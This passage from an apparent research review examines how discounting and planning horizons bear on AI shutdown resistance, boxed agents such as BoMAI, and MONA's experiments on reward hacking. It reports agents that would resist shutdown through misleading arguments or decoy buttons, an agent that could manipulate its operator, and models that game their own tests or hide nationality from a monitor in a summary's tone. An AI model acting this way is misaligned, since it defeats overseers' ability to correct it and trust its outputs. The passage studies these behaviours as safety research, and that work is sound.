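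A geometric agent would give up at most 101γ facts here. This is about 91 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so extra patience makes little difference when only one more productive step is at stake. The much larger differences in the first table come from adding up many later steps. Thornley notes that his proof also works when the losses and gains extend over several steps.

The theorem establishes what the agent prefers, but the agent will interfere with the button only if it can find a way that it considers worth the effort. Thornley doubts that the time and energy needed will deter it, or that designers can rely on training an aversion to interference. Training might make the agent averse only to particular methods, such as blocking someone's path to the button. It could still use misleading arguments, build a decoy button or recruit other agents, and a more patient agent would give up more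 to find such methods.

In the calculation above, an aversion adds to c. To stop an agent with γ = 0.999 from averting a shutdown that is otherwise certain, the total c would have to be worth at least 999 steps of reward. With γ = 0.9, 9 steps would be enough.

### From avoiding shutdown to catastrophe

None of these theorems shows that an agent would harm people on a large scale. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

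He argues that Turner and colleagues' results mostly concern a later step in the argument. If an agent already wanted to disempower humanity, its resistance to shutdown would explain why people could not easily stop it. The results do not explain why an agent would want to disempower humanity. POWER in their sense is the ability to achieve goals, and an agent could seek it for a goal such as saving the whales.

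Thorstad also questions whether counting rearrangements can predict behaviour. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that agents tend to enter it. In the corridor example, an undiscounted agent with random rewards would choose a Dreamland of 1,000 states over the three rooms with probability 1,000/1,003. If this is right, the danger has an easy solution. If a sophisticated agent would instead treat all these states as much the same, the number of states is also a poor guide to how it would respond to ordinary shutdown.

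This is a strong objection to treating every rearrangement as equally likely. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate it, saying that some rearrangements may be more likely in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The objection has less force against the calculation at the start of this section, which doesn't count reward functions. That calculation assumes that the agent gets more reward by running than by shutting down, and shows how patience affects the amount it loses by shutting down.

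Thorstad expects capable agents to learn from training that disempowering people is wrong. Part of his evidence is that GPT-4o, when asked, refused to give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. This shows the model could recognise an outrageous plan, but it is weak evidence about what an agent would do over a long task when the harm was less obvious.

### What a request to shut down changes

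Thornley's First Theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent is indifferent between two courses of events that differ only in whether it tried to manipulate the shutdown button. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this becomes implausible once a person has asked the agent to shut down, because an agent that cares about people's wishes would then prefer to comply. He compares such an agent to his dog, which would like to eat something unpleasant it has found but drops it when told to.

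The agent should also treat an urgent request to stop as evidence that continuing would be disastrous. Thorstad's example of a standard solution of this kind is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent treats human behaviour as information about what it should value. He also notes that Sven Neth has challenged the approach.

Suppose the agent concludes from a request that continuing has a 3% chance of causing lasting harm, which would lower its utility by 50 at every later step. Each later step then has an expected utility of 1 − 0.03 × 50, or −0.5, so the agent prefers shutdown at every γ above 0. Greater patience only increases the utility it would give up to be shut down, which is 49.5p at γ = 0.99.

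If the harm is instead a single loss of 1,000 at the next step, patience makes the agent harder to persuade to shut down. With γ = 0.99, it prefers shutdown if the chance of harm is above 10%. With γ = 0.999, no probability below 100% is enough, because the agent expects about 1,000 steps' worth of utility from continuing. Both examples assume that the agent's utility function counts the harm.

Thornley's Third Theorem does not require indifference to button manipulation, so Thorstad's objection doesn't refute it directly. An agent that dislikes disobeying a request can satisfy the theorem's assumptions if disobedience lowers its utility at that step. The objection is then about how much utility the agent loses by disobeying and whether it still wants to continue. Thornley would presumably reply that nobody can yet verify that training has produced a strong and general respect for such requests.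 Thorstad answers that the difficulty of making agents always do what people want does not show that they would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

Thorstad also discusses a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár that explicitly involves γ. The theorem starts with a reward function that makes shutdown optimal, then swaps the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can keep returning to. As Thorstad presents the theorem, shutdown is then no longer optimal if γ is high enough. For example, suppose shutdown gives a reward of 1 per step, and a room that the agent reaches ten steps later gives 0.9 per step, with no reward on the way. After the swap, the agent prefers the room if γ^10 exceeds 0.9, which requires γ above about 0.9895.

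Krakovna and Kramár assume that all reward functions consistent with an agent's training are equally likely, and conclude that the trained agent would probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad rejects this assumption because agents carry lessons over to new situations. A system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never encountered an albino snake.

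### Short horizons as a safeguard

If patience makes an agent willing to sacrifice more to interfere, designers could make it impatient. Thornley considers this promising but says it depends on whether people can make interference require a greater sacrifice than the agent is willing to make. For geometric weights, this means keeping c/p above γ/(1−γ) for every available method of interference.

Suppose an agent must give up at least 20 steps of reward to halve its chance of shutdown. Then c/p is 40, and the agent leaves the button alone if γ is below about 0.976, an effective horizon of 28 steps. If it later finds an equally effective method that requires giving up only 2 steps of reward, γ must be below 0.8, an effective horizon of about 3 steps. A discount rate that is safe for one agent may therefore be unsafe for a more capable one, and no positive γ is low enough if the agent can interfere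 without giving up any reward.

This safeguard also makes the agent forgo useful long projects. The agent described earlier, for example, receives a reward of 0.1 per step and can start a project that yields nothing for n steps and then 1 at every step forever.

| γ | Most it would pay to avert a certain shutdown | Longest project it would start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 21 steps |
| 0.95 | 19 | 44 steps |
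| 0.99 | 99 | 229 steps |
| 0.999 | 999 | 2,301 steps |

In every row, the length of the longest project the agent will take on is about 2.3 times the amount it will give up to avoid shutdown. If designers make this agent willing to take on projects ten times as long, it will also give up roughly ten times as much to avoid shutdown.

The same number of steps can also last for very different lengths of time. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon of 69 steps lasts about 7 seconds for an agent that acts ten times a second and more than two months for one that acts once a day. Thornley expects that an agent that cared only about the next step would seem to us to be "flailing wildly", since each action starts a new step. Fixing the horizon in clock time does not limit what the agent can do within it. An agent that acts ten times a second can take 36,000 actions in an hour.

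### Reward confined to an episode

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) combine a short horizon with physical isolation. Their agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards. It works in episodes with a fixed number of steps, and the episode ends if the operator leaves the room.

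The argument for why BoMAI would not seek power outside the room has four steps:

1. BoMAI chooses actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode.
2. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
3. By then, it has already received all the rewards for that episode.
4. No effect on the outside world can therefore increase the reward it is trying to maximise.

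The argument depends on both the short horizon and the room. Without the room, BoMAI might gain control of its rewards by acting on the outside world before the episode ended. Even inside the room, a BoMAI with a longer horizon could persuade the operator to do something after they left the room that would raise its rewards in later episodes.

BoMAI gives equal weight to every remaining step of the current episode and none to later episodes. Unlike a moving window, an episode has a fixed end. In the waiting world, an agent with a ten-step window never collects, but an agent with ten-step episodes collects at step 10. The weights fail the general test for time-consistency because steps in the next episode have no weight until that episode begins. This failure is as harmless as it is for an agent that cares only about the present step.

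Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as a human mentor would. At first, the mentor sometimes chooses BoMAI's actions for a whole episode. BoMAI asks for this more often when it expects to learn more, but they prove that the probability of asking tends to zero. They assume that BoMAI's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, which makes the algorithm far too demanding to run. The safety result also holds only in the limit and relies on a further assumption, because an agent that is still learning may have false beliefs about what affects its rewards.

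The operator can reward BoMAI for work with long-term value, such as a promising research agenda, so some long projects remain possible. But BoMAI's reward depends on what the operator thinks of the agenda before leaving the room, not on whether the agenda later succeeds. If a misleading agenda would earn a higher reward than an honest one, BoMAI has a reason to write the misleading one.

The incentive argument also does not rule out harm. BoMAI has no incentive either to cause particular effects outside the room or to avoid harmful ones. Inside the room, it could still gain by manipulating the operator. If it would lose the remaining rewards when the operator left early, it would also have a reason to keep the operator there. In a 100-step episode with a reward of 1 per step, it would give up as much as 99p in reward to do this at the first step and nothing at the last.

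### Removing the preference for a longer life

An agent could avoid the conclusion of Thornley's theorem without a shorter horizon by violating one of the theorem's other assumptions. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, on agents that have preferences only between lives of the same length. Such an agent cannot compare a longer life with a shorter one, so the proof fails at its first step. The agent can still be patient about how it uses the time it has.

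Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to collect coins. An agent could reach a button that lengthened the game, and the training rewarded it for choosing at random between the game lengths and collecting as many coins as possible within each. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

Thorstad objects that this sacrifices performance whenever a longer life would be useful. If a short game lets an agent collect 1 coin and a long one 100, an agent that chooses each length half the time collects 50.5 on average, while an ordinary agent chooses the long game and collects 100. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the total number of coins. It compares the agent only with the best policy for the same length of game. An impatient agent loses performance for a different reason, since it may refuse a long project even when it is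 certain to survive until the end.

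## Experiments that change an agent's planning horizon

The theorems describe agents that always find their best action. Working systems search only part of the future, learn from limited data and often train on imperfect rewards. Experiments can show how a change of horizon affects these systems.

### A planner that knows its world

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) gave the same planner geometric, hyperbolic and power discounting in turn. Their agent, AIμ, is a version of AIXI that knows its true environment, so differences in its behaviour should come from the discount function.

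At each step the agent has two actions. One gives a reward of 4 immediately and returns the agent to the start. The other gives a reward of 1,000, but only once the agent has taken it six times in a row. Over 200 steps, an agent that always takes the small reward collects 792, and one that always works towards the large reward collects 33,000.

The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of each action by simulating many possible futures. Lamont and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of up to 10 steps for geometric and hyperbolic weights, and 100,000 simulations of up to 7 steps for power weights. The search depth acts as a second horizon, because a planner that simulated only five steps would never find the large reward, however little it discounted future rewards. To detect broken plans, they checked whether each action matched the one the agent had planned for that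 moment one step earlier.

| Discounting | Setting | Behaviour | Broken plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ from 0.1 to 0.4 | Always takes the small reward | 0 |
| Geometric | γ = 0.5 | Switches between the two | 0 |
| Geometric | γ from 0.6 to 1 | Always works towards the large reward | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | c from 1 to 1.6 | Always takes the small reward | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | c = 1.8 | Always takes the small reward but plans to stop | 200 |
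| Hyperbolic | c from 2 to 3 | Always works towards the large reward | 0 |
| Power | Exponent −1.01 | Takes the small reward for about 100 steps, then mixes the two, then works only towards the large one | 0 |

With c = 1.8, the hyperbolic agent planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then start on the large one. Like the agent with a moving window in the waiting world, it never started. The power agent became more patient with age and kept its plans, as the theorem on time-consistency predicts. It earned 15,412, which corresponds to 15 large rewards and 103 small ones.

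These patterns match the theory, but they appeared at different settings from those the printed formulas and rewards predict. A geometric agent should switch to the large reward at a γ of about 0.36, so the agent with γ = 0.4 should already have pursued it. Lamont and colleagues attribute the erratic behaviour at γ = 0.5 to a small difference in value between the two policies, but at that setting the large reward is worth about 31 and a stream of small ones about 8.

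The hyperbolic results are harder to explain. A larger c puts less weight on later rewards, so it should make the agent less patient, but the agent became more patient as c rose. Under the printed formula, every hyperbolic agent tested should have started on the large reward at once. The power agent should also have done so at step 1, when the large reward was worth about 164 and the small ones about 10.

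The code may have used formulas other than the printed ones, or the search may have undervalued the large reward. Lamont and colleagues mention that later versions of their software may need different search settings to reproduce the hyperbolic results. Their experiment therefore shows that a running planner can postpone a task forever or become patient with age, but it is a poor guide to when either happens. If the large reward were 150 instead of 1,000, the printed formula with c = 1.8 would produce exactly the plan they recorded. Starting one step later would be worth 17.5, compared with 16.1 for starting immediately.

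Discounting can also make a planner stop gathering information too early. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares a planner that values only reward with one that also values information, in tasks where the agent cannot see the true state directly. At γ = 0.99, the information-seeking planner succeeded more often on two of the three tasks, by 7 percentage points on Diagnosis and 22 on Bandit. This advantage disappeared at γ = 0.9 and 0.95. At γ = 0.9, both planners made about six observations on Diagnosis and two on Bandit before acting, because the discount weights fell too quickly for the benefit of further observations to count. On the third task, which has only one kind of observation, both planners succeeded at least 99% of the time at every γ.

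### Shorter plans when data are scarce

An agent that learns how its world works has to plan with an imperfect model. Designers might judge the agent by its rewards under one discount factor, γ_eval, but let it plan with a smaller γ. If the model were perfect, this could only do harm. In 2015, Nan Jiang and colleagues showed that planning with a smaller γ often helps when the agent has little data.

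Errors in a model add up over a long plan because each prediction starts from the result of the previous one. If each prediction has a 5% chance of being wrong, a 10-step forecast is entirely correct about 60% of the time, and a 50-step forecast only about 8%. Planning makes the problem worse because the agent picks the plan with the highest predicted value, which is often one whose value the model overestimates.

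Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 and stop, or take a gamble that gives no reward now. With an unknown probability p, the gamble gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and otherwise it gives nothing. The gamble is worth 9p at a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and 4p at γ = 0.8. The designers judge the agent by γ = 0.9, so it should gamble if p is above 1/9. The agent estimates p as the share of successes in five past trials of the gamble.

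If p is 5%, the gamble is worth 0.45. An agent that plans with γ = 0.9 takes it after a single success in the five trials, which happens 23% of the time. With γ = 0.8 it needs two successes, and makes the mistake 2% of the time. But if p is 20%, the gamble is worth 1.8, and the agent with γ = 0.9 takes it 67% of the time, compared with 26% for γ = 0.8. A smaller γ therefore helps when most of the long plans that look good are bad and look good by chance. With unlimited data a smaller γ only does harm, because the agent with γ = 0.8 would still refuse every gamble with p between 1/9 and 1/4.

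Jiang and colleagues expressed this trade-off as an upper bound on the agent's loss, which *POMRL* (2022) restates. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound has the form

loss ≤ [1/(1−γ_eval) − 1/(1−γ)] + 2x/(1−γ)²

The bracket is the total weight the agent ignores by planning with a smaller γ. The last term is the value lost to errors in the model. It contains a square because an error can occur at any of roughly 1/(1−γ) steps and can distort a value as large as 1/(1−γ). x shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state.

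The number x also depends on how many policies could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. If the agent knows the rewards and γ is 0, only the immediate reward matters, so there is one such policy, apart from ties. With a larger γ, more policies could be optimal, and one of them is more likely to look best by accident. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that the number of such policies seems to grow gradually with γ, which makes γ useful for controlling this kind of error.

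If we treat x as fixed, the bound is lowest when the planning horizon, 1/(1−γ), equals 1/(4x). Four times as much data halves x, which doubles this horizon, until γ reaches γ_eval. For example, with γ_eval = 0.99, the bound is lowest at γ = 0.96 when x is 0.01 and at γ = 0.98 when x is 0.005. The bound is too loose to be useful for choosing γ in practice. At x = 0.01, it guarantees only that the agent loses no more than 87.5, on a scale where the best conceivable policy is worth 100.

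Experiments support the direction of the effect. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* repeats one of the 2015 experiments on randomly generated environments. Intermediate values of γ gave the best results, and the best value rose as the agent trained on more data. In *POMRL*'s experiments, the best γ also rose when the learner gave more weight to accurate prior knowledge of the environment. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) extends the bounds to agents that see only part of the state, provided the number of states is finite. It also suggests choosing γ separately for each state, because an environment may need a very high γ only because of a handful of states.

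*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) suggests that designers need to be careful about how they measure a model's quality. It tests three saved versions of a learned world model on the TwoRoom task. The version that best predicted the next step was the worst of the three at planning towards a distant goal. Success also varied widely with the distance to the goal, ranging across the three versions from 12% to 54% with one computing budget and from 14% to 80% with another.

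One possible explanation is that the more accurate model led the planner to choose more extreme actions. Because the versions also differed in how much past input they used, comparing only three of them cannot isolate the effect of accuracy. The finding does mean that low error on the next step is not enough to justify a long planning horizon. It does not contradict Jiang and colleagues, who studied what happens when more data improve the whole model.

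### Immediate reward with an overseer's foresight

A short horizon might also protect against errors in the reward. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour that the designers would not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) focuses on hacks that require at least two steps. For example, an agent might first disable a sensor and later exploit the fact that it no longer works.

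MONA, a training method from Google DeepMind, stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". For each action a in state s, training maximises

r_I(s,a) + r_A(s,a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward. The approval r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects, made without observing the action's consequences. Rewards from later steps do not affect how training changes the present action. The horizon function gives the present step a weight of 1 and all later steps a weight of 0, which is geometric discounting with γ = 0.

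Such an agent can still carry out long plans, because the approval accounts for future rewards. In the waiting world, an agent with γ = 0 and no approval collects 1/2 at step 1. If an overseer with γ = 0.9 gives waiting an approval equal to the discounted value of the best plan that follows, then waiting at step 1 earns 0.6075 and collecting earns 0.5, so the agent waits. At each later step it compares the same two values as an agent with γ = 0.9, so it also collects at step 3.

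Farquhar and colleagues prove this in general. If the approval equals the expected future value under an optimal policy, maximising immediate reward plus approval gives an optimal policy, because the value recursion maximises the same sum. If the approval equals the future value under an expert's policy, even an imperfect one, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

Suppose an expert would wait at step 1 and collect at any later step. The expert earns 2/3 at step 2, which is worth 0.6 from step 1. At step 2, an agent trained on this expert's approval compares collecting immediately, for 0.667, with waiting and then acting as the expert would at step 3, for 0.675. It waits and collects at step 3, which is worth 0.6075 from step 1. Exact approval of this kind lets the agent improve on the expert by looking one action further ahead.

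An overseer with false beliefs passes them on to the agent. For example, the agent would collect at step 1 if the overseer thought the payment never grew, and would never collect if the overseer always overrated waiting.

### MONA against ordinary reinforcement learning

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA in three environments. Both methods received the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning used rewards from the end of a task to adjust earlier actions.

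In the test-driven development experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. A second model rates whether each test is valid and correct, but not how well the tests cover the problem. The reward for the code depends mainly on the share of the model's own tests that it passes. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

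After about 500 training steps, the model under ordinary training was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used a list that was already in order, and the code returned its input unchanged. This code passed all the tests and earned a small bonus for being short, because the reward penalised long code. Later in training, the model switched to code that always returned the same constant. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list.

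Farquhar and colleagues found that, across ten runs of each method, ordinary training achieved a higher measured reward than MONA but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. MONA did better because it gave the model no reason, in the first step, to write tests that would be easy to pass later.

In the loan application experiment, the same model summarises an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalises any reference to nationality. In the artificial data, nationality always predicts the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

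Ordinary training exceeded this level, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to describe English applicants, whose applications it was supposed to reject, more negatively than Welsh ones. Its performance dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the stated nationality. The same change did not affect the performance of MONA, which scored about 0.4.

The monitor may not have taught the model to hide its reasoning. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the model gained by mentioning nationality. It still left nationality out and hid the information in its tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

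They also tested whether the two steps worked together by giving the summaries to an untrained copy of the model. Early in ordinary training, the copy's decisions were almost as successful as those of the model being trained, so the summaries worked through tendencies that both shared. Later, the trained model did much better than the copy, which suggests that it had learned to decode hints in its own summaries.

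**Camera Dropbox** is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in. The second box adds 1 to the return, and the step penalties total at most 0.5 over a full episode of 50 steps, so any agent that plans far enough ahead earns more by blocking the camera.

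In most of these experiments the agent calculated its best actions directly, so the researchers could set its horizon to any number of steps. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent pushed in one box as intended. Hacking became more common as the horizon grew. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but at some horizons it still performed well without hacking. Without any approval, short-sighted agents often failed to complete the task. In a version where blocking the camera took more boxes, and so more steps, longer horizons remained safe.

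Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks in this environment. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the final rates from the data they released. Ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA led to hacking in none and the intended behaviour in 99.9%. Heath did not repeat the full training, so these figures confirm only what the original data contain.

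MONA might have succeeded only because the agent never discovered the hack. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues started training with a network that always hacked. Training with MONA replaced the hack with the intended behaviour, so it changed the agent's incentives, not just which actions it happened to try.

Another environment gave no useful comparison between MONA and ordinary training. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach two bidders in a series of auctions to take turns winning at very low prices. Instead, both methods produced agents that bid up to their limits, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

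In all three successful tests, the researchers designed the hack in advance, and the tasks with language models last only two steps. The tests are good evidence that MONA blocks the mechanism it targets, but they provide little evidence about its drawbacks in long, realistic tasks, where an overseer would have to judge hundreds of steps.

### When the approval can be gamed

MONA makes the overseer, rather than the agent, responsible for foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, which agrees with the theoretical case for short horizons. But the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for instance by making a bad action look promising to a human rater.

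An agent that optimises only one step at a time can still find hacks that fit within that step. In a programming environment, for example, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The length of a step therefore matters as much as the number of steps. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, which may severely limit a highly capable agent.

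The method also depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In the loan environment, hacking returned when the researchers based approval on an action's outcome. They gave each summary to an untrained model and used the success of that model's decision as the approval. The agent again hid nationality in the tone of the summary, because this helped the other model guess the "correct" answer.

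Farquhar and colleagues order forms of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. Approving only actions that fit the overseer's own plan is among the safest forms but also the most restrictive. They expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful an action will be if the agent continues the task, without observing what the agent does next. If the overseer lets the agent finish the task and then approves in proportion to the final reward, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning.

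Outside predictions can bring back the same problem. Suppose the overseer asks a prediction market how successful a loan summary will be. The traders may notice the nationality hidden in it and correctly predict a high reward, without mentioning that the designers would object. The overseer would then approve the hack.

Heath tested approval from simple learned classifiers in Camera Dropbox. One classifier estimated the probability of intended behaviour, another estimated the probability of hacking, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates. The table compares the best reported run with the original results.

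| Training | Approximate training steps | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1,000,000 | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 1,000,000 | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 1,536 | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The agent failed most of its attempts, and an agent that cannot push one box into the hole is unlikely to block a camera and push in two. Heath acknowledges this and adds that most settings had only one run. With as much training as in the original experiments, the agent might learn the intended behaviour or start to hack.

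The overseer's limits also affect performance. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that expert observers first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would rarely, if ever, produce such a move, because no human overseer would have approved it in advance. In Go this would only hurt performance, since the rules define winning exactly. But when the reward may be wrong, an overseer cannot easily tell a brilliant surprise from a harmful one. Farquhar and colleagues therefore do not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose failures they expected developers to be able to detect and correct.

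### Training horizons and acquired goals

In the grid world where the agent calculates its actions directly, the horizon is part of the agent. With a one-step horizon, later outcomes can affect the agent's choice only through the approval. A language model's training horizon, by contrast, determines which rewards adjust the model but doesn't directly determine what the model will pursue after training.

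Myopic training can produce behaviour that extends over many steps. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of language models, which are trained to predict one word at a time yet write coherent paragraphs. This possibility limits their safety argument. They state that MONA removes an incentive for multi-step hacking but does not guarantee that none will occur, because other training may have given a model a character that leads it to hack anyway. They cite Richard Ngo, who argued in 2020 that myopic training may not prevent a system from learning to optimise internally.

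In the loan experiment, the model continued to leave out nationality after the monitor was reversed and the new reward favoured mentioning it. That habit was harmless, but a long-term goal learned in earlier training might persist in the same way.

Even perfect myopic optimisation can lead to a long hack by accident. If the first step of a hack happens to earn a high immediate reward, the agent will take it, and the rest of the hack may then be within reach. A longer horizon also does not always bring more reward. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The short-sighted agent does better because the best first step happens to look best in the short term too. Farquhar and colleagues therefore could not prove that a given horizon rules out a given class of hacks.

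None of the MONA experiments measures the horizon of a trained model's own goals. An experiment could do this by giving the model a new task without any approval and letting it choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. If the model chose the later reward, it would have some patience that the training objective did not require. A single choice would not be enough to show this, since the model might only be imitating patient people or following the task's instructions.

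Google DeepMind's wider safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), gives myopic training a limited role, as one of several designs that restrict what an agent optimises. Shah and colleagues expect it to greatly reduce an agent's opportunities to exploit a badly specified reward, even when nobody can detect the exploitation. They also expect it to reduce performance somewhat, and say that a very powerful agent could still exploit the approval. The plan is not an independent assessment of MONA, because four people worked on both.

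Shah and colleagues note that most designs of this kind have not been tested in frontier systems, and name myopic training with approval as the exception. Calling it an exception is generous, because the tests used a small model from 2024 on two-step tasks. Shah and colleagues call for more experiments to measure how much the method reduces performance.

Shah and colleagues' account of misalignment also explains why a model's training horizon cannot establish what goals it has. They trace harmful behaviour either to faulty training inputs, such as a wrong reward, or to flawed beliefs and goals that arise in the model for other reasons. MONA acts on the reward. If a model acquires a long-term goal in some other way, a myopic reward gives it no further reason to pursue that goal, but may not remove it. Shah and colleagues consider misalignment easier to identify and address when a model has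 no long-term goal, so the horizon of the model's own goals matters most for safety, and these experiments do not measure it.

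## Measured time preferences in people and language models

Researchers can also try to measure a horizon directly by asking an agent to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Economists and psychologists have asked people such questions for decades, and researchers have asked language models since 2023. The answers imply a discount function, but a model's actions in a long task may follow a different one.

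### From choices to a discount function

A single choice gives only a bound on how much a person discounts later money. If someone takes $100 now over $120 in a year, and utility is proportional to money, their weight on money a year away is below 100/120, or about 0.83. Researchers therefore vary one of the amounts until the choice switches. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from over 2,000 people, includes a price list that does this. Each line offers a choice between $6 in a week and an amount now, which rises from $3 to $7 down the list. If x is the lowest amount the person would rather have now, the implied yearly discount rate is (6/x)^52 − 1.

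Such lists can be very coarse. Switching at $6 implies a rate of 0%, switching at $5.75 about 810%, and switching at $5.50 over 9,000%.

Now suppose a person is indifferent between $100 now and $150 in 12 months. The weight on the later date is 100/150, or 2/3, which gives

γ^12 = 2/3, so γ ≈ 0.967 per month

1/(1 + 12c) = 2/3, so c ≈ 0.042 per month

Both curves fit this answer perfectly, so the researcher needs to ask about a second delay to choose between them. For a payment in five years, the geometric curve predicts that the person will want $759, and the hyperbolic curve predicts $350.

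The calculation also depends on how utility varies with the amount of money. If utility is the square root of the amount, the same answer implies a weight of 0.816 and a γ of 0.983. The effective horizon, which covers half of the total weight, doubles from about 20.5 months to 41.

### What people choose

In 1981, the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money later would be as good as $15 now. The table converts the median answers into monthly values of γ and c.

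| Delay | Median answer | Weight | Implied γ | Implied c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $20 | 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.333 |
| One year | $50 | 0.30 | 0.905 | 0.194 |
| Ten years | $100 | 0.15 | 0.984 | 0.047 |

A geometric discounter would have the same γ in every row. In *Exponential discounting anomalies*, Collins reports a similar pattern, with implied yearly rates that fall from 277% to 63% as the delay grows from three months to three years.

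The constant c changes too, so a simple hyperbola also fits these medians poorly. Raising its denominator to the power 0.4 gives a much better fit, with weights of 0.75, 0.35 and 0.14 when c = 1.05. *Discounting of delayed rewards* (Myerson and Green, 1995) found that "hyperbola-like" curves described the choices of individual young adults better than geometric ones. A finite total requires a power above 1, and 0.4 is well below that, but answers about ten years are weak evidence of how people discount an endless future.

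Hyperbolic weights can reverse a choice as both rewards come closer. For example, a person may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Leonard Green and colleagues tested such choices in 1994. In an example Collins gives, they offered $20 now or $50 in three months, then added a week to both delays. People who preferred the smaller sum could switch to the larger one when both delays grew. In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, 34 of 36 subjects switched from the larger reward to the smaller one as both delays shrank.

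These experiments varied the delays in the question, so they did not directly test whether people abandon their plans. The quadratic agent's choices can switch in the same way, even though it always keeps its plans. To show time-inconsistency directly, researchers would have to ask about the same two dates again when those dates are nearer.

Other features of the questions affect the results. Someone who doubts that the later payment will arrive should discount it for that reason alone, as in the models of an unknown hazard. Someone who can borrow and save at 5% should accept any safe offer that pays more than 5%, however impatient they are to spend. Some experiments pay real money and others use hypothetical sums. People also discount large sums less steeply than small ones. A horizon function cannot represent this by itself because it gives each date one weight whatever the amount. A 2002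 literature review by Shane Frederick, George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue found yearly discount rates from 0% to thousands of percent.

### What language models choose

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as survey participants who were paid in tokens. The models chose between 1,000 tokens in one month and a larger amount one to 36 months later, at yearly interest rates from 5% to 200%. Goli and Singh asked in 22 languages and reversed the order of the two options half the time.

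Goli and Singh found that GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22% of the time, whatever the interest rate. No discount function can describe this, because a larger payment on the same date should be more attractive. GPT-4 responded to the interest rate but chose the later reward only 16% of the time, which implied a yearly discount rate of roughly 170% to 220%. When asked to think step by step, it chose the later reward 34.5% of the time, and the implied discount rate fell to between 120% and 150%. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted hyperbolic curves to choices with delays from one month to 50 years and found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people.

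Some later studies report the opposite. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries, and the models clustered at the patient end. Four of them, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, had a yearly discount factor above 1, as if money became more valuable the later it arrived. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues gave small models a standard questionnaire of 27 money choices and estimated c to be between 0.0016 and 0.0041 per day, compared with 0.013 for people.

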